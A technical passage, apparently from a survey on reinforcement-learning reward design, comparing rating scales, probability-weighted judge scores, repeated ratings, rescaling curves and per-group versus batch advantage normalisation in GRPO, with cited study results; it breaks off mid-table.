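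Newer models can use just as few of the available labels. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models grade Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave all 15 essays in a cross-grading test either 3.5 or 7.5. In a larger set of 150 grades, the only others it gave were an occasional 1.5 or 5.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses of the right length, so they may have contained distinctions that the grades did not reflect. A policy trained on such grades would in practice receive a pass/fail reward.

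### Tests of longer and shorter scales

Direct comparisons of scale length mostly favour about five points, but the advantage is smaller than it first appears. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on how models use long-term memories, tested scales of 5 to 10 points with three judges and 30 samples. Exact agreement was 40.0% with five points and 13.3% with ten. Some of this drop occurs simply because more labels give judges more ways to disagree. When the researchers grouped the scores into broader bands, agreement was 70.0% with five points and 63.3% with ten, a difference of two samples.

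*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimated the reliability of a judge's ratings, meaning how much of their variation reflects quality. Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 for dialogue coherence, with similar gains for naturalness and engagingness. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain and sometimes lowered reliability.

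*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the widest range of scales. Six models and twelve graduate students rated 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between the average model rating and the average human rating, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. Adding points therefore did not consistently reduce agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the 0–10 scale did best.

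This experiment varied the range of the rating scale, not the number of labels, because raters could use fractions on every scale. Someone rating from 0 to 5 could write 4.35. Changing the range alone affected the judgments. After conversion to a common range, a model's own ratings on the three scales agreed at 0.949 on average for toxic text but only 0.740 for MT-Bench. The agreement measure penalises a judge for being too generous overall, which has no effect in GRPO, so the scale that agrees best with people may not be the best one for training.

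A reliability figure also depends partly on which samples the judge rated, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each rating 50 times with two OpenAI models and found that 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise. The other 55.3% came from differences between questions. A rollout group contains answers to a single question, and these usually differ less. If the variance from real differences were a quarter as large within a group and the noise stayed the same, those differences would account for only 24% of the group's score variance.

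### Adding levels or merging them

In some training runs, a finer reward produced a spread of rewards in more groups. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries. With a hit-or-miss reward, only 6.5% of groups had any spread. A graded reward raised this to 44%, and the search results improved by up to 6% on a measure of how often the answer appeared in the top three documents.

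Bansal and colleagues present the graded reward mainly as a remedy for groups in which every attempt fails, but all eight rewrites missed in only 18.3% of their groups. If that figure and the 6.5% of groups with both hits and misses describe the same set, all eight rewrites hit in about 75% of groups, and the binary reward was saturated mostly at the top of its scale.

The graded reward combined a judge's marks of 0, 1 or 2 on four criteria with a score for where the right documents appeared in the results. Much of the added spread could have come from the document score, which involves no judge. Even so, 56% of groups remained uniform. Rewrites are short, and some may have been identical, so no scale could have separated those.

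*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes switching to a coarser scale when training a system that writes long research reports. The judge first marked each criterion as fully, partly or not satisfied, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The developers considered the middle mark noisy, so they merged it into one of the other two, depending on the kind of criterion. They say this made training converge faster.

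Merging grades also hides some improvements. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) describes two training runs that differ on a three-grade scale but become indistinguishable once 0 and 0.5 both count as a fail. A policy that progressed from useless answers to half-right ones would get no extra reward. Every finite scale hides some changes this way, and a finer one hides fewer if the judge can detect them.

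Before training, a developer can check whether a finer scale adds information by having the judge rate a sample of rollout groups twice on each scale. If pairs that tied on the coarse scale keep the same order in both ratings on the fine scale, the extra labels carry information, but if about half of them swap, the labels are noise. A consistent order can still be wrong. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that a single judge's bias towards particular systems limits its reliability however much data is added, so the check also needs some pairs that people have ranked.

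## Fractional scores from a judge's probabilities and repeated ratings

A developer can also get a finer reward without changing the scale. Before a language model writes a rating, it computes a probability for every possible next token, but the software normally keeps only the chosen token. Two answers can therefore both get a 10 even though the judge assigned a much higher probability to 9 for one of them. The probabilities preserve this difference, and averaging several ratings of the same answer can recover it.

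### The expected score

The expected score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each:

$$E = \sum_s s\,p_s$$

The sum covers only the labels on the scale. The software first rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which discards any probability on tokens that aren't ratings.

| Answer | Probability of 10 | Probability of 9 | Printed rating | Expected score |
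|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 | 9.90 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 10 | 9.55 |

If A and B made up a whole rollout group, the printed ratings would give both an advantage of zero. The expected scores, which require no extra output from the judge, average 9.725, so A would get +0.175 and B would get −0.175 before any per-group scaling.

Some models write the label 10 as two tokens, 1 and 0, so software that reads only the first token can count a 10 as a 1. Suppose the judge gives the first token a probability of 0.95 for 1 and 0.05 for 9, and nearly always follows the 1 with a 0. The software would compute an expected score of 1.4, when the correct value is almost 10. Scales from 1 to 9 or from 1 to 5 avoid the problem.

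Liu, Iter and colleagues used the judge's expected score in *G-Eval* (2023) to grade machine-written text with GPT-4. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues used it as the reward for reinforcement learning, in a variant called direct RLAIF. Wang, Zhang and Choi say in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) that both papers noted benefits of the expected score, but that neither compared it with the printed rating.

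### Expected scores against printed ratings

Wang and colleagues made that comparison with four judges. Their main test, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. A judge gets 1 for scoring the better answer higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the wrong order. The table shows the results when the judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 9, either after writing a short explanation or without one.

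| Judge | Printed, after explanation | Expected, after explanation | Printed, no explanation | Expected, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

The expected score did better in all eight comparisons here and in 92 of 120 across the whole study. The other comparisons included a second dataset and judges that were given both answers together.

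Ties explain almost all of the gap. When GPT-4o rated answers without an explanation, its printed ratings tied on 17% of the pairs, and the expected score put the better answer first in 72% of these. Since a tie counts as 0.5, that adds about 3.7 points, close to the actual gain of 4.0. Llama's printed ratings tied on 35% of the pairs, and the expected score was right on 69% of these, which accounts for 6.7 points of the 7.1-point gain. On pairs whose printed ratings differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

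More labels did not have the same effect when Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a scale from 1 to 99, again without an explanation.

| Judge and score | Tie rate, 9 labels | Tie rate, 99 labels | Accuracy, 9 labels | Accuracy, 99 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, printed | 17% | 20% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o, expected, rounded to a whole number | 16% | 3% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o, expected | – | – | 88.0% | 86.7% |
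| Llama-3.1-8B, printed | 35% | 24% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, expected, rounded to a whole number | 26% | 7% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, expected | – | – | 79.3% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o's printed ratings tied slightly more often on a scale with eleven times as many labels. One reason is that GPT-4o gives round numbers more probability. In one setting, it gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036 and each number next to one only 0.002. The most probable label is therefore usually a round number, even when the overall distribution has shifted. The expected score reflects that shift, and nine labels were enough for it to do so. The longer scale did improve printed ratings when the judge wrote an explanation before rating, by 1.0 point for GPT-4o and 3.8 for Llama.

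### What an explanation does to the probabilities

Leaving out the judge's explanation raised the expected score's accuracy by 6.5 points and the printed rating's by 1.4 points, averaged over the four judges.

When the judge writes an explanation before its rating, the spread of its probabilities narrows. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. For Llama it fell from 0.8 to 0.5. Once the judge has written that an answer is complete and accurate, a high rating is nearly certain to follow. The probabilities then reflect only the doubt that remains after that particular explanation, even though the judge might easily have written a different one.

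Suppose a quarter of the judge's explanations for the translation that left "Circuit" out of an American court's name would mention the omission and lead to a 6, and the rest would not mention it and lead to a 10. The expected score is then 9. But if the software reads the probabilities after one explanation that doesn't mention the error, it gets a score very close to 10, the same as for a complete translation.

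The advice to skip the explanation may not apply to newer judges that reason at length before a verdict, because Wang and colleagues tested only one prompt for short explanations. Their result agrees with the training runs by Zhang and colleagues, in which yes/no judging usually led to better policies when the verdict came first, although those runs used printed verdicts rather than probabilities.

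### Why printing "3.8" is not enough

*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains why asking the judge to print a decimal does not give the same information. To write 3.8, a judge chooses the 3, then the point, then the 8. The probability of the 3 covers every score from 3.0 to 3.9, so it does not measure confidence in 3.8. The probability of the 8 applies only after the judge has written the 3, so it gives no information about scores that begin with a 4.

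Suppose a judge would write .8 after a first digit of 3 and .1 after a first digit of 4. If it gives 3 a probability of 0.95 for one answer and 0.55 for another, with the remaining probability on 4, it prints 3.8 for both, but the expected scores are 3.82 and 3.94. To compute the expected scores, the software would have to follow each possible first digit to the end of the number. Models also split numbers into tokens differently, so the decimal digits of 3.85 may be one token, 85, or two, 8 and 5.

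Training a judge to print decimals has a related weakness, because ordinary language-model training rewards the judge for giving the correct next token a high probability, regardless of how far the other numbers are from the target. If the target is 3.8, a judge that writes 3.1 gets the first digit right while one that writes 4.0 does not, although 4.0 is much closer.

Expected Value Alignment (EVA) keeps whole numbers in the text and trains the probabilities behind them. The judge, called Leibniz, rates steps in proofs written for Lean 4, a language in which software can check mathematics. It writes a critique and then a whole number from 1 to 5 for each of three qualities: logic, fit with the current state of the proof, and clarity. The training loss is

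$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.5\,\overline{(E - t)^2}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss on the written output, $t$ is an expert's decimal score, and the bar denotes the average over the three qualities. If the expert gave 3.8, the text should contain a 4. A judge with probabilities of 0.4 on 3 and 0.6 on 4 has an expected score of 3.6, so that quality has a squared error of 0.04.

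Ji and colleagues compared three versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 400 test records. Mean squared error and correlation measure how closely each version's scores match the experts'.

| Judge | Squared error, logic | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed whole numbers | 0.485 | 0.725 | 78.5% |
| Added numerical output, no critique | 0.312 | 0.782 | 81.2% |
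| EVA | 0.334 | 0.824 | 84.6% |

EVA ordered 6.1 percentage points more pairs correctly than the judge that printed whole numbers. But it differed from that judge in two ways: it learned from the experts' decimals, and the software read its probabilities. Ji and colleagues do not report expected scores for the ordinary judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reading the probabilities alone. Each test pair had a correct and a flawed proposal, and some flaws were glaring, such as using the Pythagorean theorem to prove an inequality about natural numbers. Answers from one policy are usually more alike than these pairs.

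Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, provide direct evidence that ratings still tie when a judge prints decimals. They used reinforcement learning to train judges, including a pointwise judge that rates answers from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. This judge earned a reward for a pair of ratings only if it scored the better answer higher. The table shows results on two sets of answer pairs, PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, with ties counted as wrong.

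| Judge | PPE, ties | PPE, right order | JudgeBench, ties | JudgeBench, right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained as a judge | 25.1% | 42.9% | 26.9% | 46.3% |
| J1, 8B | 9.4% | 53.8% | 8.0% | 57.7% |
| J1, 70B | 13.7% | 65.0% | 16.6% | 60.0% |

The 8B judge improved mainly by tying less often. Without the tied pairs, its accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 59.4% on PPE and fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on JudgeBench. The 70B judge tied more often than the 8B judge but was more accurate.

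### Averaging repeated ratings

A developer can also have the judge rate each answer several times and use the average. With $k$ whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, the total can be any whole number from $k$ to $10k$, so the average can take $9k+1$ values. Four ratings allow 37 values and 32 ratings allow 289. The compute needed for judging rises $k$-fold.

As $k$ grows, the average approaches the expected score. For answers A and B, which have expected scores of 9.90 and 9.55, the chances of each outcome are as follows.

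| Ratings per answer | A scores higher | Tie | B scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 78.6% | 16.6% | 4.9% |
| 16 | 98.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Reading the probabilities once would give the right order every time, with a fraction of the compute. Repeated ratings make more sense when the judge explains them, because the explanation can differ each time. In the "Circuit" example, sixteen ratings would almost certainly include at least one 6.

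The ratings must also be sampled at random from the judge's full probability distribution. Software that always picks the most probable token would produce the same explanation and rating each time. A common setting called top-p 0.95 keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches 95%. If the judge gives a 10 a probability of 0.96, this setting removes every other rating, so every sample is a 10.

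Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 sampled ratings per answer. This raised accuracy on PPE Correctness from 53.8% to 60.7% for the 8B judge and from 65.0% to 74.8% for the 70B judge, and ties became rarer as the number of ratings grew. Part of the gain came simply from having fewer ties, because breaking the original ties by coin toss would have raised accuracy to about 58.5% and 71.9%. The averages were two to three points more accurate than that, so they contained some extra information about quality.

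Another judge, DeepSeek-GRM, combines 32 judgments by voting, with help from a second model called a meta reward model. In the figures that Whitehouse and colleagues cite, this raised its accuracy from 86.0% to 90.4% on RewardBench and from 62.2% to 65.2% on PPE overall. Some of the gain may come from the meta reward model rather than from repeated judgments.

### Whether the fractions track quality

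A fractional score helps training only if the better answer tends to get the higher fraction. When printed ratings tied in the judgment-distribution study, the better answer had the higher expected score 62–72% of the time, depending on the judge and the dataset. This is better than chance but would still push a policy in the wrong direction on roughly a third of these pairs. The study counted ties anywhere on the scale, so the figure may not hold when both answers get the top rating.

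The probabilities can't add knowledge that the judge lacks. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, Mistral-7B's printed ratings were right 50.5% of the time and its expected scores 49.1% when it gave no explanation. Ties between printed ratings would give a policy no update, but expected scores would turn nearly all of those ties into preferences, about half of them wrong.

The expected score also combines quality and uncertainty in one number. An answer with a probability of 0.9 on 10 and 0.1 on 1 has an expected score of 9.1, slightly higher than the 9.0 of an answer that the judge would certainly rate 9. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting a measure of downside risk, which would lower the uncertain answer's score to about 6.5 and leave the other unchanged. On RewardBench, this raised accuracy slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

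Some judges put nearly all the probability on one label. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.999 to a score of 10 for one answer and 0.9999 for another, with the rest on 9, the expected scores differ by only 0.0009. Rounding differences in the judge's computations might affect that gap as much as the answers do. Repeated ratings would not help, since the first answer would get a 9 only about once in a thousand ratings.

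The probabilities may also be hard to obtain. OpenAI's interface gave Wang and colleagues only the 20 most probable tokens. That is usually enough for nine labels, but when the judge chose among 99 labels without giving an explanation, a noticeable share of the probability fell outside the list. Some interfaces return no probabilities, so a developer using them can only estimate the expected score from repeated ratings.

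A developer can test whether the fractions give a stable order by rewording the grading instructions and checking whether the order changes. Running the judge twice on the same prompt is a weaker test, because the same text produces almost the same probabilities each time and the order would look stable even if it were arbitrary. To test whether the fractions track quality, the developer can have people rank answers that all got a 10 and check whether the expected scores agree with that ranking more often than chance.

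### Yes/no probabilities for rubric criteria

The same method works for the criteria in a rubric. The judge answers "Yes" or "No", and the software computes

$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "No" has 0.08, the criterion earns 0.9 of its weight. Suppose two answers graded with the earlier medical rubric get a yes on all three positive criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and neither recommends the dangerous drug. Printed verdicts would give both a reward of 1. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 for one answer and 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60 for the other, the rewards are 0.955 and 0.895.

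*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested such probabilities on fixed sets of answers, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. It also tested probes, which are small classifiers that read the judge's internal activations instead of its output. The probes learn from GPT-4o's verdicts to predict whether an answer meets a criterion. The table gives results on science questions as macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights yes and no verdicts equally and equals 1 when all verdicts match.

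| Judge | Printed verdict | Yes/no probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The yes/no probabilities clearly beat the printed verdicts for the two larger judges but hardly at all for the two smaller ones. The probe's result shows that the 1.7B judge's activations contained useful information about the criteria, but little of it reached the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Fine-tuning that judge to write verdicts reversed the order, with the printed verdict scoring 0.708 and the probability 0.520.

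The test turned each probability back into a yes or no at a cut-off of 0.5, so these results do not measure the value of fractional scores. The prompts also differed, as the judge had to print a 1 or a 0 in one case and answer "Yes" or "No" in the other.

### Fractional rewards in policy training

Wang, Ji, Whitehouse and their colleagues all tested their scores on fixed sets of answers, and none trained a policy on the scores. The small-judge study did run GRPO, but it used probes and printed verdicts as rewards rather than yes/no probabilities. A probe also outputs a probability between 0 and 1 for each criterion, so the runs still show how fractional rewards behave in training.

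The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote four answers to each science question. After 800 steps, GPT-4o scored each trained policy on 100 held-out questions, on which the untrained policy had scored 0.232. The other columns describe the rewards in eight rollout groups saved from the end of each run.

| Reward judge | Policy's final score | Mean reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with every reward above 0.95 |
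|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.911 | 0.032 | 12.5% |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 100% |
| 8B printed verdicts | 0.594 | 0.706 | 0.102 | 12.5% |

The 8B probe had agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed answers, but training on its rewards produced the worst of the three policies. Although its rewards were fractions, they had saturated so completely that answers in the same group received nearly equal rewards, unless per-group scaling enlarged the remaining differences. Rewards from the printed verdicts varied most within a group, about three times as much as the 1.7B probe's, because a weighted sum of verdicts can also take many values.

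The reward figures are rough because they come from only eight groups per judge. Each judge also rated answers from the policy it had trained, so the saturation could be a result of poor training as well as a cause of it. The 1.7B probe's lead over the printed verdicts is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.573–0.708 and 0.523–0.662). But high answer quality cannot explain the 8B probe's near-perfect rewards, because GPT-4o gave that policy's answers only about half the maximum score.

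## Rescaling the scores

When the 8-billion-parameter probe served as the judge, rewards within a group had a standard deviation of about 0.0005. A developer could spread them out by multiplying them by 1,000 or by applying a curve that stretches the top of the scale. Either change takes one line of code and no further calls to the judge, but two short proofs show limits to what it can achieve.

### Adding and multiplying

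Suppose the software replaces every reward $r_i$ in a group with $a r_i + b$, where $a$ is positive. The group mean becomes $a\bar r + b$. The standard deviation becomes $as$, because adding a constant does not change the spread. The new advantage is

$$A'_i = \frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\bar r + b)}{a s + \varepsilon} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \varepsilon/a}$$

Without the small constant $\varepsilon$, this is exactly the old advantage. With it, multiplying the rewards by $a$ has the same effect as dividing $\varepsilon$ by $a$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the probe's rewards produce advantages at 83% of full size, and multiplying the rewards by 1,000 brings the advantages to almost full size. With the smaller default of 0.000001, the advantages are at 99.8% before any rescaling. *SetGRPO* (2026) tested four such transformations on fixed groups of answers and found no systematic change in the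 updates.

The proof applies only to the total reward. Suppose one answer gets 9 from the judge and 1 for format, and another gets 7 and 2. The first wins by 10 to 9. If the developer triples the format score, the second wins by 13 to 12. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that such reversals can occur and prevents them by standardising each component before adding them up. In a nearly saturated group, however, standardising would give the judge's one-point differences as much weight as large differences in another component.

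### Equal scores stay equal

Rescaling can't separate tied ratings, because if $r_1 = r_2$, then $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$ for every function $f$. The same holds for formulas that use the whole group, such as replacing ratings with ranks, as long as equal ratings get equal ranks. Separating two 10s in a meaningful way requires information beyond the rating, such as the judge's probabilities or its verdicts on individual criteria.

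With per-group scaling, applying an increasing function to the scores doesn't change the advantages in a group with only two different ratings, because the scaling already removes the size of the gap between them. If each answer has a 98% chance of the top score, such a function therefore has no effect on about 99% of groups of eight.

### Bending the scale

With three or more different ratings, a curve can change the advantages. One that stretches the top of a ten-point scale is

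$$f(s) = -\ln(10.5 - s)$$

| Rating | Advantage | Transformed rating | Advantage after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.76 | 0.69 | +0.90 |
| 10 | +0.76 | 0.69 | +0.90 |
| 9 | +0.15 | −0.41 | −0.30 |
| 6 | −1.68 | −1.50 | −1.51 |

The 10s remain tied, but the transformation moves the 9 from above the group's average to below it, so training now makes that answer less likely instead of more likely. This happens because the curve makes the step from 9 to 10 as large as the step from 6 to 9 (1.10 in both cases).

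A curve that widens the gap between high scores is useful if, for example, a 10 means that a translation has no errors, a 9 means that it has one, and the judge can reliably tell the two apart. If the judge gives 9s and 10s at random to equally good answers, the curve makes this inconsistency more harmful by enlarging the difference in reward. Curves that flatten high rewards shrink that difference and are meant to limit exploitation of the judge.

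The transformation also changes how styles of answer compare on average. A style that always scores 9 has a higher average than one that scores 10 half the time and 6 half the time. After the transformation, both average −0.41, so training no longer favors the more reliable style. This could be a problem for medical advice.

### A reward for questions about the heart

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, combined a mild curve with several other terms. They wanted rewards that would vary within a group. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave a yes/no verdict on each criterion. Their "Complexity" reward is

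$$r = 20\,\hat s^{\,1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 26}\right), \qquad \hat s = \max(0,\ s_+ - 0.5\,\rho)$$

where $s_+$ is the share of the available positive points that the answer earned, $\rho$ is the share of the available penalty points that it incurred, and $n$ is the number of criteria in the rubric. A second version, "Hybrid", uses

$$r = \max(0,\ 15\,s_+ - 4.5\,\rho) + 5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 for an answer that meets every positive criterion without incurring a penalty, and 0 otherwise.

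The bonus for long rubrics cannot break a tie, because all answers to a prompt have the same $n$ and the bonus multiplies their rewards by the same number. Per-group scaling then removes that number, along with the factor of 20. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that the bonus produces larger gradients on demanding prompts, but the GRPO formula they give divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the bonus.

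The exponent of 1.2 slightly widens gaps near the top but leaves equal scores equal. The Hybrid version's 5-point bonus does not break ties either, because it goes only to perfect answers, which already share the highest base score. The bonus does widen the gap between perfect answers and the rest. With 18 equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets 17 earns 14.2 points and a perfect one earns 20.

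The penalty term can break ties that a plain weighted sum produces. Under the earlier medical rubric, the answer in jargon and the answer recommending a dangerous drug both earned 0.8. In the new formulas, the jargon answer has $s_+ = 0.8$ and no penalty, while the dangerous answer has $s_+ = 1$ and $\rho = 1$. Both formulas now favour the safer answer, with scores of 16.8 against 9.6 under the Complexity reward and 12 against 10.5 under the Hybrid reward.

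This separation reflects quality only as far as the rubric does. Because $\rho$ is a share, how much one mistake lowers the score depends on how many others the rubric lists. If the rubric had four more penalties of 2 points each, none of which applied here, $\rho$ would drop from 1 to 0.2. The dangerous answer would then have $\hat s = 0.9$ and score higher than the one in jargon. The formula can also create ties, because an answer that incurs every penalty gets 0 under the Complexity reward whether it earned half the positive points or none.

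Ahmadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with six answers per prompt and one prompt per update, so if all six answers received the same score, the whole update had no signal from the judge. They excluded prompts with fewer than four criteria, whose rewards tended to be trivial. The table gives accuracy on 500 heart-related questions from the medical benchmark HealthBench.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
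| None (starting model) | 36.2% |
| Weighted sum with fixed category weights | 39.6% |
| One overall rating from the judge | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 49.8% |
| Complexity | 50.2% |

Both new rewards clearly beat the two older ones, but the comparison does not show why. The weighted-sum baseline already gave partial credit, and it differed from the new rewards in both its weights and its formula. The Complexity and Hybrid results differ by two questions, as expected if the bonus for long rubrics had no effect.

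GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge in the evaluation, so part of the gain could reflect its scoring biases. A clinician co-author reviewed 56 answers from the Complexity model and found 61% acceptable, but judged that eight could cause serious or life-threatening harm if a patient acted on them without further clinical input. The review did not include the starting model, so it can't confirm the improvement.

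### One vote that counts as forty

Fractional rewards can go wrong even when every fraction is accurate. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the policy writes eight lists of 20 titles for each Reddit request, and GRPO compares the titles at each position across the lists. One of the rewards tested was the fraction of people answering the request who had named a given title.

Suppose 40 people answered. At one position, one list has a title that one person named, and the other seven lists have titles that nobody named. The rewards are 0.025 and seven zeros. The reward for the named title is 0.0219 above the mean, and the standard deviation, computed with $n-1$, is 0.0088, so the title's advantage is +2.47. If all 40 people had named the title, its reward would be 0.875 above the mean and the standard deviation would be 0.354, so its advantage would still be +2.47.

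In the run that diverged, the lists grew from about 150 tokens to more than 400 as the KL divergence climbed to 47. One remedy was batch-level scaling:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_{\text{batch}} + \varepsilon}$$

The mean still comes from the answer's own group, but the standard deviation comes from all the rewards in the batch, in this case the 384 rewards at the same list position. With a batch standard deviation of 0.088, the title with one vote gets +0.25 and the title with forty gets +9.9, which restores the ratio of 1 to 40.

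With batch-level scaling, the policy kept improving past the point where the other run had failed. Some instability remained, though. The KL divergence spiked as high as 10.6, and without a length control, the lists later grew past 20 titles.

The fortyfold amplification is a worst case. With list length controlled and requests sampled equally, the averaged reward worked slightly better with per-group scaling than with batch-level scaling. The policy's lists contained 22.5% of the titles people had named, compared with 22.0% for batch-level scaling.

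The problem was milder in another set of runs, which drew requests with many replies more often. The reward in these runs averaged the votes of one, two, four or all of the people who had replied. When every run used the same fixed scale, the policy's scores for finding the named titles rose with the number of votes, from 23.5% to 24.0%, 24.7% and 24.9%. With per-group scaling, the scores were 24.0%, 24.3%, 24.7% and 23.7%, so the most fine-grained reward, which averaged everyone's votes, gave the worst result of the four.

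The paper's preferred reward avoids fractions by giving 1 to any title that someone named and 0 to the rest. For eight lists with both hits and misses, the standard deviation is then between 0.354 and 0.535, so per-group scaling can change one group's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.51. The drawback is that a title with one vote gets the same reward as a title with forty.

### Scaling by group, by batch or not at all

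The same ratings can lead to quite different updates under the three kinds of scaling. Each batch in this table has two groups of ratings. The first group is always 10, 10, 10, 9. The second is 9, 7, 6, 4 in the first two columns and 10, 10, 10, 10 in the last.

| Scaling | The 9 in 10, 10, 10, 9 | The 4 in 9, 7, 6, 4 | The 9 in a saturated batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| By group | −1.73 | −1.39 | −1.73 |
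| By batch | −0.36 | −1.20 | −2.27 |
| None | −0.75 | −2.50 | −0.75 |

Per-group scaling penalizes the answer rated 9 more than the poor answer rated 4. Batch-level scaling keeps the ratio between the two penalties the same as without scaling. But when almost the whole batch is saturated, the batch's standard deviation is also small. The uniform group lowers it further, and the advantage of the 9 becomes larger in magnitude than under per-group scaling. Batch-level scaling therefore protects against noise from saturated groups only when they make up a small part of the batch.

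*ViRA* (2026), a paper on agents that zoom into large images, applies batch-level scaling to small penalties added to a correctness reward. If all twelve answers in a group are correct and one receives an extra penalty, however small, per-group scaling gives it −3.32. A wrong answer in a group that is half correct gets only −1. The agent could therefore learn to avoid an extra zoom more strongly than a wrong answer.

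*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when rewards take only two values, the update from a group under GRPO is proportional to $\sigma$, the standard deviation of its rewards. Without the division by $\sigma$, the update is proportional to $\sigma^2$. If the higher reward has a probability of 0.98, $\sigma$ is 0.14, compared with 0.5 for an evenly split prompt. All else being equal, the nearly saturated prompt gets 28% of the evenly split prompt's update with per-group scaling and 8% without it. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves that per-group scaling also magnifies rating errors more when a group's spread is small.

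Dropping the scaling also changes the size of the updates, which complicates comparisons. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the advantages. If a developer removes the division and changes nothing else, the KL penalty becomes relatively stronger and can limit the policy's learning. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan a car's path, therefore multiplies the unscaled advantages by a fixed constant. In that task, groups with unsafe paths had more varied rewards, so per-group scaling had given the least weight to the cases most important for safety.

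The choice of scaling can affect the final result of training as well as its speed. In a test with a bonus for diverse answers, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* found that per-group scaling moved the predicted final balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and trained models came within 0.01 of the prediction.

Per-group scaling sometimes works better than batch-level scaling. In the recommender study, it did better by 0.7 percentage points for the 2-billion-parameter model with yes/no rewards, but there was no difference for the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models.

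### Noisy ratings, one threshold at a time

A judge that gives the same answer different scores on repeated ratings adds noise that no choice of scale removes. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) measured this noise by having Qwen3-30B rate eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, scoring every answer 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10. For some answers, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points.

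They summarised the consistency of the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all 16 rounds rank the answers identically and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. The median was 0.614, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between the rankings from two rounds. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs at least 0.9. A low W can also mean that the eight answers were about equally good.

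The ODRPO method splits each rating into yes/no questions: is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10? At each threshold, it computes an advantage for each answer by subtracting the group's pass rate from the answer's result (1 or 0) and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's results. It then adds up each answer's advantages across all thresholds. A threshold that every answer passes contributes nothing, so four answers all rated 10 still get zero advantages.

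Suppose four answers deserve 9, 8, 8 and 7, but the judge mistakenly gives the last one a 1.

| Method and last rating | The 9 | Each 8 | Last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rated 7 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| GRPO, rated 1 | +0.78 | +0.47 | −1.72 |
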